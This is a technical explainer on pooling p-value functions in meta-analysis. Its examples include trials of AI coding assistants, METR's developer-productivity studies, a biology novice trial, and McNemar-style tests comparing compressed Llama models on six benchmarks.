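Using two functions also removes an arbitrary choice. *A comparison of combined p-value functions for meta-analysis* (Held, Hofmann and Pawel, 2025) shows that when Fisher's method supplies both limits from one function, the interval depends on whether the analyst tests for an increase or a decrease. In the paper's example of seven randomized trials of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with COVID-19, the effect is the logarithm of the odds ratio for death, so negative numbers mean fewer deaths. Testing for a decrease gives a 95% interval from −0.54 to −0.10, which suggests that the drugs save lives. Testing for an increase gives −0.58 to 0.49, which is compatible with either fewer or more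 deaths. Using a different function for each limit gives a single interval, −0.58 to −0.10.

It also gives Fisher's method the best Bahadur slope at both ends, because each limit now comes from the lower tail of a combined function.

### Coverage and width in simulations

Luo and colleagues checked the guarantee on their 19 pairs of simulated experiments. They split 10 to 30 units at random into two equal groups in some experiments and randomized within blocks of two to ten units in others. The outcomes came from a skewed distribution, and the true effect was zero. In 5,000 repetitions for each pair, the combined 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.7% to 96.1% of the time with Fisher's method and 94.3% to 96.1% with the double-exponential method. Some figures slightly below 95% are expected with this many pairs and random error in each simulation.

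Combining the experiments usually narrowed the intervals. For two experiments with 16 units each, the median widths were 2.72 and 3.64 for the separate experiments, 2.19 when combined with Fisher's method, and 2.16 when combined with the double-exponential method. Across the 19 pairs, the double-exponential intervals were typically about 1% narrower than Fisher's. The simulations did not include Stouffer's method, so they do not show which method is best overall.

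In most pairs, the combined interval was narrower than the narrower of the two single intervals in over 90% of repetitions. When one experiment had 10 units and the other had 30, this fell to 77% for Fisher's method and 79% for the double-exponential method, because equal weights let a small, noisy experiment count as much as a larger one. For example, with Stouffer's method and normally distributed estimates, if the larger standard error is $r$ times the smaller, the combined interval is $\sqrt{2}\,r/(1+r)$ times as wide as the more precise experiment's interval. The combined interval is therefore the wider of the two whenever $r$ exceeds $1+\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.4.

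Luo and colleagues then weighted the two experiments in proportion to their sample sizes, which made the percentages consistent with those for the other pairs. Sample sizes are known before the results, so these weights keep the coverage guarantee.

The results contain a second exception besides the pair with 10 and 30 units, which the paper describes as the only one. With two experiments of ten matched pairs each, Fisher's method beat the better single interval in only 81% of repetitions. Weighting by sample size can't help there, because both experiments have 20 units but differ in precision, with median interval widths of 3.94 and 2.48.

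Weighting by precision would address this directly, but the analyst normally has to estimate precision from the data. Hannig and Xie note that inference with such estimated weights is valid only in large samples. Singh and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated pairs of normal samples with the same mean but different variances. With samples of 3 and 4, nominal 95% intervals from the usual precision-weighted average contained the true mean only about 85% of the time. With samples of 30 and 40, they did so about 93% of the time. The double-exponential method, applied to exact confidence distributions, stayed close to 95% throughout. Its intervals were slightly wider, by 3% to 8% on average with samples of 100 and 140.

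### The vocabulary experiment

The 2020 preprint by Luo and colleagues illustrates the method with the experiment in which 235 students had either vocabulary or mathematics training before a vocabulary test. They split the students into groups of 100 and 135 and treated each group as a separate experiment. In the first group, 44 students had vocabulary training, and in the second, 72 did.

| | Difference in mean score | 95% interval |
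|---|---|---|
| First group (100 students) | 8.19 | 6.89 to 9.48 |
| Second group (135 students) | 8.14 | 6.94 to 9.35 |
| Combined, Fisher | | 7.19 to 8.92 |
| Combined, Stouffer | | 7.29 to 9.04 |
| Combined, double-exponential | | 7.20 to 9.13 |

The combined intervals are roughly 20% to 30% narrower than the better single interval. The premises hold almost automatically because every student took the same course and the same test. Treating the two groups as independent is also valid if students were split without regard to which training they had. Given that 44 students in the first group and 72 in the second had vocabulary training, every choice of 44 from the first group was then equally likely, whatever happened in the second. The example therefore shows how to do the calculation but does not test how the method performs when two separate teams run their own experiments.

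Fisher's interval is off-centre because the preprint computed both limits from tests in the same direction. If we treat the two individual curves as normal and repeat the calculation, we reproduce all three combined intervals to within about 0.01. Under the same approximation, the later rule, which uses a separate function for each limit, would move Fisher's upper limit from 8.92 to about 9.14.

The published article drops the split and analyses all 235 students together. Its 95% interval is 7.24 to 10.72, twice as wide as Fisher's combined interval in the preprint and wider than the interval for either part of the sample. If the data are the same, the interval should run from about 7.2 to 9.0, because the preprint gives an overall difference of 8.11 and the intervals for the two groups imply a standard error of about 0.45 for the whole sample. The article's lower limit matches this range,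 but its upper limit is too high and is probably an error.

### Treating each study as a block

The overall difference of 8.11 is lower than the difference in either group. Students in the first group had higher average scores with both kinds of training, and fewer of them took the vocabulary course, so merging the raw scores slightly understates the course's effect. An analyst who pools raw data should therefore keep the studies separate and shuffle the treatment labels only within each one.

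The analyst can treat the studies as blocks of one large randomized experiment. For each candidate effect, the analyst lists every combination of assignments that the separate randomizations could have produced and calculates a weighted sum of the studies' differences in means for each combination. The p-value is the proportion of combinations whose sum is at least as extreme as the observed one. This test is valid under the same premises as the general recipe, but it requires the individual outcomes from every study rather than only each study's p-value functions.

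In preliminary simulations, Luo and colleagues found that combining p-value functions worked better than the blocked test when there were many small experiments. This can't be true for experiments as small as the trials with four programmers. If two offices each run one, the blocked test has $6 \times 6 = 36$ possible assignments, so its p-value can be as low as 1/36, or 0.028. Fisher's method can't go below 0.127, because it treats each trial's minimum p-value of 1/6 as if p-values were continuous. The blocked test needs three such trials before its 95% interval is narrower than the whole number line, while Stouffer's method needs five and Fisher's needs nine.

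Luo and colleagues also describe a hybrid that converts each study's p-value back into the corresponding difference in means in that study's randomization distribution, then adds these differences. They prove that the resulting intervals are never wider than those from the blocked test. However, the combining function changes with $\theta$, which makes the calculation slower.

### When the two results disagree by chance

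Often only two laboratories will have results to compare, and the choice of combining function then matters a great deal. Suppose each study's estimate is normally distributed with a standard error of 1 point, so its 95% interval is 3.92 points wide. The table gives the width of the combined 95% interval when the two estimates are identical and when they are 3 points apart. If the true effect is the same in both studies, the estimates will differ by at least 3 points in about 3% of pairs.

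| Method | Identical estimates | Estimates 3 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Fisher, one function for each end | 3.08 | 2.07 |
| Double-exponential | 3.05 | 2.10 |
| Edgington | 2.43 | 4.52 |

All four methods have at least 95% coverage over many repetitions if the studies share the same effect. When the studies disagree, Fisher's method and the double-exponential method give narrower intervals, because the higher estimate makes low values of $\theta$ implausible and the lower estimate makes high values implausible, which leaves only a small range between them. A reader could mistake that narrow interval for strong agreement. Edgington's method gives a wider interval when the studies disagree. An analyst who tries all four methods and reports the narrowest interval loses the coverage guarantee, so the analyst has to choose a method in advance.

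Edgington's method fits the general recipe because a sum of p-values never falls when one of them rises, so Luo and colleagues' proof covers it for randomization tests, with $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ combined separately. *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (Pawel, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) applied it, using normal approximations, to 1,226 real pairs of studies from the reports of Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. More than half of all meta-analyses in those reports contain just two studies.

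| Method | Interval contains both estimates | Interval stays within the range of the two studies' intervals | Interval is narrower than both studies' intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edgington, equal weights | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Edgington, weights of 1/standard error | 98% | 100% | 70% |
| Common-effect average | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Random effects, DerSimonian–Laird | 96% | 91% | 72% |
| Random effects, Hartung–Knapp | 100% | 7% | 2% |

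Random-effects methods have to estimate how much true effects vary between studies, and two results give very little information about that. The Hartung–Knapp method allows for this uncertainty by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 12.7, which makes most of its intervals too wide to be useful. For two trials of antibiotics for sore throat, both of which found a clear benefit, its interval for the log odds ratio ran from −17.90 to 12.46. Edgington's method gave an interval from −4.25 to −1.04, and the common-effect interval ran from −3.57 to −2.10.

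Edgington's method and the common-effect average agreed on statistical significance in 91% of the pairs. In most of the others, only the common-effect result was significant. Edgington's unweighted 95% interval is always wider than the common-effect interval when the squared gap between the estimates, divided by the sum of their squared standard errors, exceeds 0.78. This holds for any ratio of the two standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap that large in about 38% of pairs with a common effect, so the extra width is often due to noise.

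Unequal precision is a bigger problem. In one pair of studies, the unweighted interval was very wide even though the estimates were nearly identical, because one study was far less precise. Pawel and colleagues suggest weighting each study by one over its standard error as a compromise, but the exact guarantee no longer holds when the standard errors are estimated.

The evaluation describes how the intervals behave but does not measure their coverage, because the true effects in these 1,226 pairs are unknown. An interval can contain both estimates and still miss the true effect. Pawel and colleagues say the German institute would need a systematic simulation study before it could replace its standard common-effect method.

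## Randomized trials of people working with AI

Trials that randomize which people or tasks get AI assistance fit Fisher's theory better than benchmarks do. But to pool several of these trials, an analyst still has to show that they estimate the same number.

### Three experiments with one coding assistant

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each firm randomized its software developers' access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the developer typed. The main outcome is the number of pull requests a developer completes per week. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding it to the shared code.

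| Firm | Developers | Period | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | Access for about half; 616 people drawn individually, 1,130 in whole teams |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | Access for 61%, drawn individually |
| Third firm | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | Access for everyone, with a random start date for each team |

A randomization test can follow each of these designs. For Microsoft, the analyst redraws the treatment assignments of the 616 individuals one by one and reassigns each team as a unit. For Accenture, the analyst reshuffles assignments among individuals, and for the third firm, the analyst reshuffles start dates among whole teams. The analyst can then combine the three p-value functions.

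Shuffling individuals without regard to their teams would make the results look too precise. The Microsoft teams had 6.2 members on average. If a fifth of the variation in output is between teams, the variance of a comparison between equal-sized teams is about $1 + 5.2 \times 0.2 = 2.04$ times the variance from shuffling individuals, so the interval would be 30% too narrow.

The firms randomized access to Copilot, but many developers with access did not use it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5% only after two reminders in February 2023. Cui and colleagues therefore use an instrumental-variable estimate, which in its simplest form divides the offer's effect on output by its effect on use. This estimates Copilot's average effect on the developers who adopted it because of the offer. They also give more weight to weeks in which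 adoption differed most between the two groups.

A Fisher test can handle this too. To test whether Copilot adds $\beta$ pull requests per week, the analyst subtracts $\beta$ from a developer's count in every week after that developer adopted it. If adoption adds $\beta$ for every developer and the offer affects output only through adoption, the adjusted counts would have been the same whoever received the offer. The analyst then reshuffles the offers to see whether the adjusted counts differ between the groups by more than chance would explain.

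### Pooling the three results

Running those tests would require the firms' data, but the published estimates and standard errors are enough for an approximation. Treating each estimate $\hat\theta_i$ as normal with standard error $s_i$ gives the curve $\Phi\big((\theta - \hat\theta_i)/s_i\big)$.

The last row of this table combines the three curves using Stouffer's method with weights of $1/s_i$. Effects are percentages of the average number of pull requests before the experiment.

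| Experiment | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Height at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.38 | 12.88 | 2.1 to 52.6 | 0.017 |
| Accenture | 17.94 | 18.72 | −18.8 to 54.6 | 0.169 |
| Third firm | 54.03 | 42.63 | −29.5 to 137.6 | 0.103 |
| Combined | 26.08 | 10.30 | 5.9 to 46.3 | 0.006 |

The combined estimate and standard error necessarily match the ones that Cui and colleagues report, because they used the usual precision-weighted average. Microsoft gets 64% of the weight, Accenture 30% and the third firm 6%.

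Other pooling rules give similar answers here. Stouffer's method with equal weights puts the middle of the curve at 28.2, with a 95% interval of 6.2 to 50.1. Fisher's method, with a separate function for each end of the interval, gives 3.1 to 50.8.

The choice of weights mattered much more in an earlier version of the analysis. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a set of slides from October 2024 (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024), reported effects of 31.87, 8.69 and 51.42, with standard errors of 14.36, 4.37 and 40.58. The pooled figure of 30.66 was a simple average. Weighting by precision would have given 11.1, with a standard error of 4.2, because the Accenture estimate of 8.69 had by far the smallest standard error. By 2025 Accenture's standard error had grown from 4.37 to 18.72.

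Accenture started a fourth experiment in April 2023 but abandoned it after layoffs that included 42% of the participating developers. Cui and colleagues explain in an appendix that the layoffs hit both groups about equally, but nobody recorded the control group's use of Copilot until October. Assuming that the control group did not use it before then, they estimate an effect of −39.18%, with a standard error of 36.78. Including this result lowers the pooled estimate to 21.34% and the lower end of the 95% interval from 5.9 to 1.9. Leaving it out of the main analysis is defensible because the data are poor, but it was also the only experiment with a negative estimate for pull requests. Readers could not judge how much the exclusion matters if Cui and colleagues had not published the result.

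### Do the firms share one effect?

The three estimates for pull requests differ by no more than chance would explain. A standard test for heterogeneity, meaning real differences between the effects, gives a p-value of 0.73. This is weak support for a common effect because the estimates are noisy. If the true effects at Microsoft and Accenture were 40 percentage points apart, a comparison of the two estimates would detect the difference less than half the time.

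The results for builds, which developers run to compile their code and check that it works, give more reason for doubt. Copilot raised the number of builds by 23.19% at Microsoft (standard error 14.20) and by 92.40% at Accenture (standard error 26.78). The gap of 69 points has a p-value of 0.02. The precision-weighted average is 38.38%, with a 95% interval of 13.8 to 63.0, which excludes the Accenture estimate. If the firms' effects differ, the interval is at best for a weighted average of the two, with 78% of the weight on Microsoft.

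Even for pull requests, the estimand may differ between firms. Cui and colleagues point out that a pull request at Accenture changes a client's live code and has to pass several rounds of review. Before the experiment, developers there completed 0.13 pull requests a week, compared with 0.86 at Microsoft. The developers whom the offer persuaded to use Copilot may also differ. Managers at Accenture encouraged their staff to use it, while Microsoft sent emails, so Microsoft's adopters may have included more people who expected to benefit.

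A common effect is more plausible as a percentage than as a raw count. The estimates correspond to about 0.24 extra pull requests per week at Microsoft, 0.02 at Accenture and 0.39 at the third firm. Precision weighting on this scale would give Accenture 95% of the weight, because its low counts make its standard error tiny. The pooled effect would be 0.035 pull requests per week, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.08, which is 4% of Microsoft's usual output. This effect is not significantly different from zero, whereas pooling the percentages from the same three experiments gives a clear positive effect.

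Cui and colleagues also report estimates that do not rely only on the random offers. These compare changes in output between developers who had adopted Copilot and those who had not, whatever their reason for adopting. They look much more precise, with a pooled standard error of 1.72 instead of 10.3. But the estimates are 7.63% at Microsoft (standard error 2.49), 52.65% at Accenture (9.46) and 1.70% at the third firm (2.47), and gaps this large would arise by chance about one time in a million if the true effect were the same at all three firms. Developers might adopt a coding assistant when they are about to do a lot of coding, which would bias the comparison. A pool that weights studies by their stated precision would favour these estimates over the randomized ones.

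### A constant effect on the logarithm of time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial that randomized tasks instead of people (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed real pieces of work on software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%.

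The tasks ranged from minutes to hours of work, so a constant effect in minutes makes little sense. Suppose AI cuts a two-hour task by 18%, which saves about 22 minutes. It can't also save 22 minutes on a task that takes 15. A constant percentage is possible for both tasks, and on the logarithmic scale a constant percentage is a constant difference:

$$T_i(1) = e^{\beta}\,T_i(0) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \log T_i(1) - \log T_i(0) = \beta,$$

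where $T_i(1)$ is the time that task $i$ takes with AI allowed and $T_i(0)$ is the time without it. A Fisher test for a 19% slowdown would therefore assume that a task that took 60 minutes with AI would have taken 50.4 without it.

The analyst can also divide each task's time by the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. The test is still exact because the developers made these forecasts before the coin flip. Dividing by the forecasts removes much of the noise due to task difficulty. Becker and colleagues instead adjust for the forecasts with a regression. Without any adjustment, the slowdown would be 34%, partly because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be harder, with forecasts averaging 116 minutes compared with 106 for the others.

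Here too, the reshuffling has to follow the study's design. The researchers randomized 25 early tasks in blocks, so the analyst should reshuffle those within their blocks and reassign each of the other 221 by an independent coin flip.

The reported interval for $\beta$ runs from $\log 1.02 = 0.020$ to $\log 1.39 = 0.329$, which implies a standard error of about 0.079. The approximate confidence distribution is $\Phi\big((\beta - 0.174)/0.079\big)$. The formula $e^\beta - 1$ converts any limit read from this curve to a percentage without changing its coverage, because the conversion preserves order.

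Taking logarithms makes a constant effect more plausible but does not guarantee it. In this trial, three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but there was no slowdown on the tasks where developers had expected AI to save the most time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) finds speedups of 5% to 25% in METR's later data, depending on the task and the developer. Cui and colleagues could not use logarithms because developers had no pull requests in 63% of weeks at Microsoft and 87% at Accenture, and zero has no logarithm.

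### Selection before and after the coin flip

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR (2026) reports that AI cut their times by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Combining the two groups on the logarithmic scale gives a cut of about 6%, with an interval from roughly 16% less time to 5% more.

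METR calls this an unreliable signal of AI's effect, mainly because of which developers and tasks entered the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. It thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimate.

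This selection happened before the coin flips, so it does not invalidate the randomization test for the tasks that developers submitted. But it changes the estimand from the effect on developers' ordinary work to the effect on work they were willing to do without AI. Some of this selection also occurred in the first trial. In the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

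Selection after random assignment is worse in principle because it can undo the randomization. In the second trial, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. An analyst who reshuffles only the finished tasks assumes that developers would have finished the same tasks under any assignment. The first trial had less of this problem. Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who completed all their tasks showed a similar slowdown of 21%.

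Pooling can't remove a bias that all the estimates share. If every trial is missing the tasks on which AI helps most, adding trials narrows the confidence interval around an underestimate of the effect.

METR's two trials also show that independent randomization is not enough to justify pooling. Ten developers took part in both trials, but the coin flips were separate, so the randomization tests are independent. Pooling all the results would give a slowdown of about 2%, with an interval from 7% less time to 12% more. But the first trial's result and the combined result of the second differ by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.01). The AI tools had also changed between the trials, so the pooled figure does not estimate the effect of either generation of tools.

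### Hours per task and code changes per week

Cui and colleagues measure tasks per week, while METR measures hours per task. The two results could be pooled if developers spent all their time on tasks of fixed size, because 26% more tasks per week would then mean 21% less time per task.

However, coding is only part of a developer's job. Suppose AI cuts the coding time for each task by 20%. A developer who spends the saved hours on more coding completes 25% more tasks, while one who spends them in meetings completes no more. The same effect on hours per task can therefore lead to different effects on weekly output. Becker and colleagues also object that AI can change the number of pull requests without changing the amount of work, for example if developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before the coin flip.

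An analyst can combine p-values without a common scale to test the global null, the hypothesis that none of the studies has an effect. The two-sided p-values are about 0.011 for the pooled Copilot result and 0.028 for METR's first trial, and Fisher's method combines them into 0.003. This is good evidence that AI changed something in at least one of the studies. But the Copilot result is an increase in output and METR's is an increase in the time taken, so the combined p-value does not show whether AI makes developers more productive.

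### What a non-significant trial adds

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did with AI and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did without it.

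The one-sided p-value for a benefit is 0.759. If AI made no difference to anyone, the same nine people would have succeeded whichever group they were in, and the p-value is the chance that random assignment would put at least four of them in the AI group. The chance of at most four is 0.49, so there is no evidence of harm either. Neither number is the probability that AI has no effect.

A reader who counts votes would record this trial as one for "no effect". A confidence distribution keeps much more of the information. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On the logarithmic scale, this implies a standard error of about 0.61 and the following approximate heights:

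| Ratio of success rates, AI to no AI | Height of the curve |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 2.62 | 0.98 |

The trial had so few successes that one-sided tests at the 5% level would reject neither a halving nor a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that AI would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15. The curve's height at that ratio is about 0.95, so a benefit that large is on the borderline of rejection.

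Such a trial moves a pooled estimate only slightly towards 0.79. If another trial of the same outcome had a standard error of 0.2, this one would get about 10% of the weight. Non-significant results can also strengthen the evidence for an effect. For pull requests, adding the non-significant results from Accenture and the third firm to Microsoft's lowers the one-sided p-value from 0.017 to 0.006, whereas counting how many results were significant would have favored "no effect" by two to one.

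Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the five tasks within their trial. They could not treat these as five independent experiments, because the same people attempted all of them and had to succeed at one task before starting another. Using a Bayesian model that allows for differences in skill between participants, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

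Pooling the trial with other studies of novices in biology would be harder to justify. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on computer-based tasks. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The odds ratio for the main outcome in the laboratory trial is 0.78. A precision-weighted average of the two is about 3.4, with an interval from 2.2 to 5.4, but 89% of the weight goes to the computer-based tasks. Readers concerned about laboratory work could wrongly conclude that AI more than triples novices' odds of success there.

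## One compressed model tested on six benchmarks

The trials of AI assistance randomized the treatment but measured different outcomes. Benchmark comparisons don't randomize anything, but a single team can hold nearly everything except the model fixed, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) did at Amazon in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. Developers often compress a language model by storing its numbers in fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run, and they want to know whether the compressed version makes more mistakes. The team ran Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and several compressed versions of it on the same 25,282 items from six benchmarks. It used the same harness throughout, recorded a pass or fail for every item and published the counts for every benchmark. Missing results and mismatched treatments are therefore minor concerns, and the remaining difficulty is combining the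 results from six benchmarks into one conclusion.

### Losses and gains

One compressed version, called KV-FP8, uses 8-bit numbers for attention, the step in which the model relates each word to earlier ones, and for the cache that stores intermediate results of that step. Its answers compare with the original model's as follows:

| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Compressed right** | 9,487 | 1,042 (gains) |
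| **Compressed wrong** | 1,241 (losses) | 13,512 |

The compressed version has 199 fewer right answers, a drop of 0.79 percentage points. Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that only the items on which the two sides disagree help to decide which is more accurate. Kübler and colleagues call these items flips. If the two versions are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the number of losses behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the exact one-sided McNemar test gives

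$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}} \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k}.$$

For 1,241 losses in 2,283 flips, p is 0.000017.

An analyst who knew only the two accuracies would have to treat them as independent. The standard error of the drop would then be 0.44 points, and the 95% interval would run from −0.07 to 1.65. The paired data give a standard error of 0.19 points and an interval from 0.42 to 1.16. Arawjo (2026) recommends intervals on paired differences in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, because comparing the two versions on the same items cancels the noise they share.

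### The same test as a sign-flip test

Each item scores +1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 if the versions agree. A sign-flip test reverses the sign of each score at random and checks how often the total is at least as high as the observed one. The zeros never change, and each loss or gain becomes +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the total depends only on the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The two tests therefore give the same p-value if every pattern of signs is included. With a random sample of patterns, Kübler and colleagues got 0.2192 on artificial pass/fail data, compared with 0.2201 from the exact formula.

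The sign-flip test also works for scores between 0 and 1. On TruthfulQA, with answers scored by how closely they resemble a reference answer, the test gave a p-value of 0.00001 for a 4-bit version of the model. Converting the scores to pass or fail first raised the p-value to 0.042, because the test then ignores a fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

Both tests assume that the model labels are exchangeable on each item and that the items are independent. Kübler and colleagues justify this by treating the items as random draws from a larger population, although they acknowledge that people may have picked them by hand.

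The test can also be used with fixed items if the outputs vary. Suppose item $i$ produces a loss with probability $l_i$ and a gain with probability $g_i$. Its contribution to the variance of $b - c$ is $l_i + g_i - (l_i - g_i)^2$, but the coin-toss calculation uses $l_i + g_i$. The test is therefore conservative in large samples if some items favour the original and others the compressed version, and these differences cancel out overall.

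Counting the same item more than once makes p too small. For example, a benchmark with 60 losses and 40 gains gives a p of 0.028. If the analyst reran it ten times, got identical answers and counted the items in each run as new, there would be 600 losses and 400 gains, and p would fall below one in a billion. Kübler and colleagues avoid this by averaging each item's score over the runs and then applying the sign-flip test to the averages.

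### Answers that flip without compression

Some answers change between runs even when the model is unchanged, because computers round numbers as they add them. Rounding means that $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and which other requests the machine is handling. Without these differences, every run should have been identical, since the team set the temperature to zero so that the model always picked the most probable word. A plain rerun flipped 1.3% of the scores. Using one chip instead of eight flipped 2.4%, a different type of chip 2.7%, and different software 2.8%.

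In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, where the model writes out solutions and a tiny early difference can change the rest. Because the 163 losses and 168 gains nearly balance, McNemar's test does not reject this harmless rerun, whereas a test for any change at all would.

The flip rate alone is a poor measure of lost accuracy for the same reason. Another compressed version, FP8, flipped 8.7% of the scores, almost as many as KV-FP8's 9.0%, but its 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains are no evidence that it is less accurate. Kübler and colleagues point out that an earlier rule of thumb, which treats a flip rate of 5% or more as a warning, would flag both versions.

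### Three ways to combine the benchmarks

The hypothesis for the six benchmarks together is the global null, that compression has not changed the accuracy on any of them. The alternative is that accuracy fell on at least one. Kübler and colleagues test this in three ways:

- **The pooled test** adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and runs one McNemar test on the totals.
- **The largest-drop test** calculates $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ for each benchmark and takes the highest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses for every benchmark to see how often the highest value would be at least that large.
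- **Fisher's method** runs a McNemar test on each benchmark and combines the p-values, as for independent experiments.

Suppose one benchmark has 60 losses and 40 gains, and another has 33 losses and 27 gains. Their separate p-values are 0.028 and 0.26. The table shows the combined p-values, both for these counts and with the second benchmark's losses and gains swapped.

| Losses and gains | Pooled | Fisher | Largest drop |
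|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 and 33–27 | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.054 |
| 60–40 and 27–33 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.054 |

The pooled test gives the strongest evidence when scores fell on both benchmarks and the weakest when one score rose, because gains on one benchmark cancel losses on the other. The largest-drop test gives the same result in both cases. Kübler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with up to 20 benchmarks. The pooled test detected a small decline across all benchmarks most often, the largest-drop test was best at detecting a decline on just one, and Fisher's method was in between.

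Fisher's method also depends on what the analyst counts as a benchmark. If the analyst enters the first benchmark as two separate halves, each with 30 losses and 20 gains, Fisher's p-value rises from 0.044 to 0.065. The pooled p-value doesn't change, because every flip counts equally however the analyst groups the items.

### Results for the compressed versions

| Version | Losses | Gains | Change in accuracy (points) | Pooled p | Largest-drop p | Fisher p |
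|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| FP8 | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| w8a16 | 577 | 549 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| KV-FP8 | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.000017 | 0.00093 | 0.00044 |

All three tests agree about KV-FP8. They disagree about w8a16, which stores the model's weights in 8 bits and does the rest of the calculation in 16. The counts for each benchmark, with p-values from the exact formula, show why:

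| Benchmark | Items | KV-FP8 losses–gains | p | w8a16 losses–gains | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 5,761 | 250–234 | 0.25 | 79–83 | 0.65 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1,192 | 25–25 | 0.56 | 17–4 | 0.004 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 23–23 | 0.56 | 30–26 | 0.34 |
| MATH (hard competition problems) | 5,000 | 448–347 | 0.0002 | 303–270 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 12,032 | 479–393 | 0.002 | 138–163 | 0.93 |
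| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | 16–20 | 0.80 | 10–3 | 0.046 |

Most of the evidence against KV-FP8 comes from MATH and MMLU-Pro. A software bug forced the team to run MATH on one chip for KV-FP8, while the original model ran on eight. This flaw probably matters little, because moving the original model to one chip produced 178 losses and 160 gains on MATH, and the pooled p-value for KV-FP8 is still 0.006 without MATH.

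The case against w8a16 is much weaker. Without GPQA, Fisher's p-value would be 0.17 instead of 0.013, and the GPQA result is based on only 21 flips. Those flips may not be independent. GPQA comes in three nested sets of 546, 448 and 198 questions, which add up to exactly the 1,192 items here, so many questions probably appear two or three times. If the 21 flips came from about ten distinct questions, split 8 to 2, Fisher's p-value would be about 0.07.

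Kübler and colleagues flag a version if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This rule guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 15%, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. They also tested six compressed versions of this model. Multiplying Fisher's p-value for w8a16 by six, a standard correction to account for this, gives 0.08. The result therefore gives a developer reason to rerun w8a16 on new science questions, but it doesn't prove that w8a16 got worse.

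### What rejecting the global null leaves out

Rejecting the global null is evidence that a model got worse on at least one benchmark, but it doesn't show which one or by how much, and the model may have improved on others. The team also tested a pruned version of the base Llama-3.1 8B model, which developers had made by removing many of the weights and then retraining the model. Fisher's p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-35}$. Accuracy fell from 19.0% to 12.7% on MATH and from 32.9% to 29.4% on MMLU-Pro, but it rose from 8.0% to 13.3% on IFEval and from 38.5% to 46.6% on MuSR. A developer who needs a model to follow instructions might still prefer the pruned version because of its higher IFEval score.

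Rejection doesn't identify the cause either. A 4-bit version of the larger Llama-3.3 70B model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the software that ran it, because a spot check with other software showed a much smaller drop.

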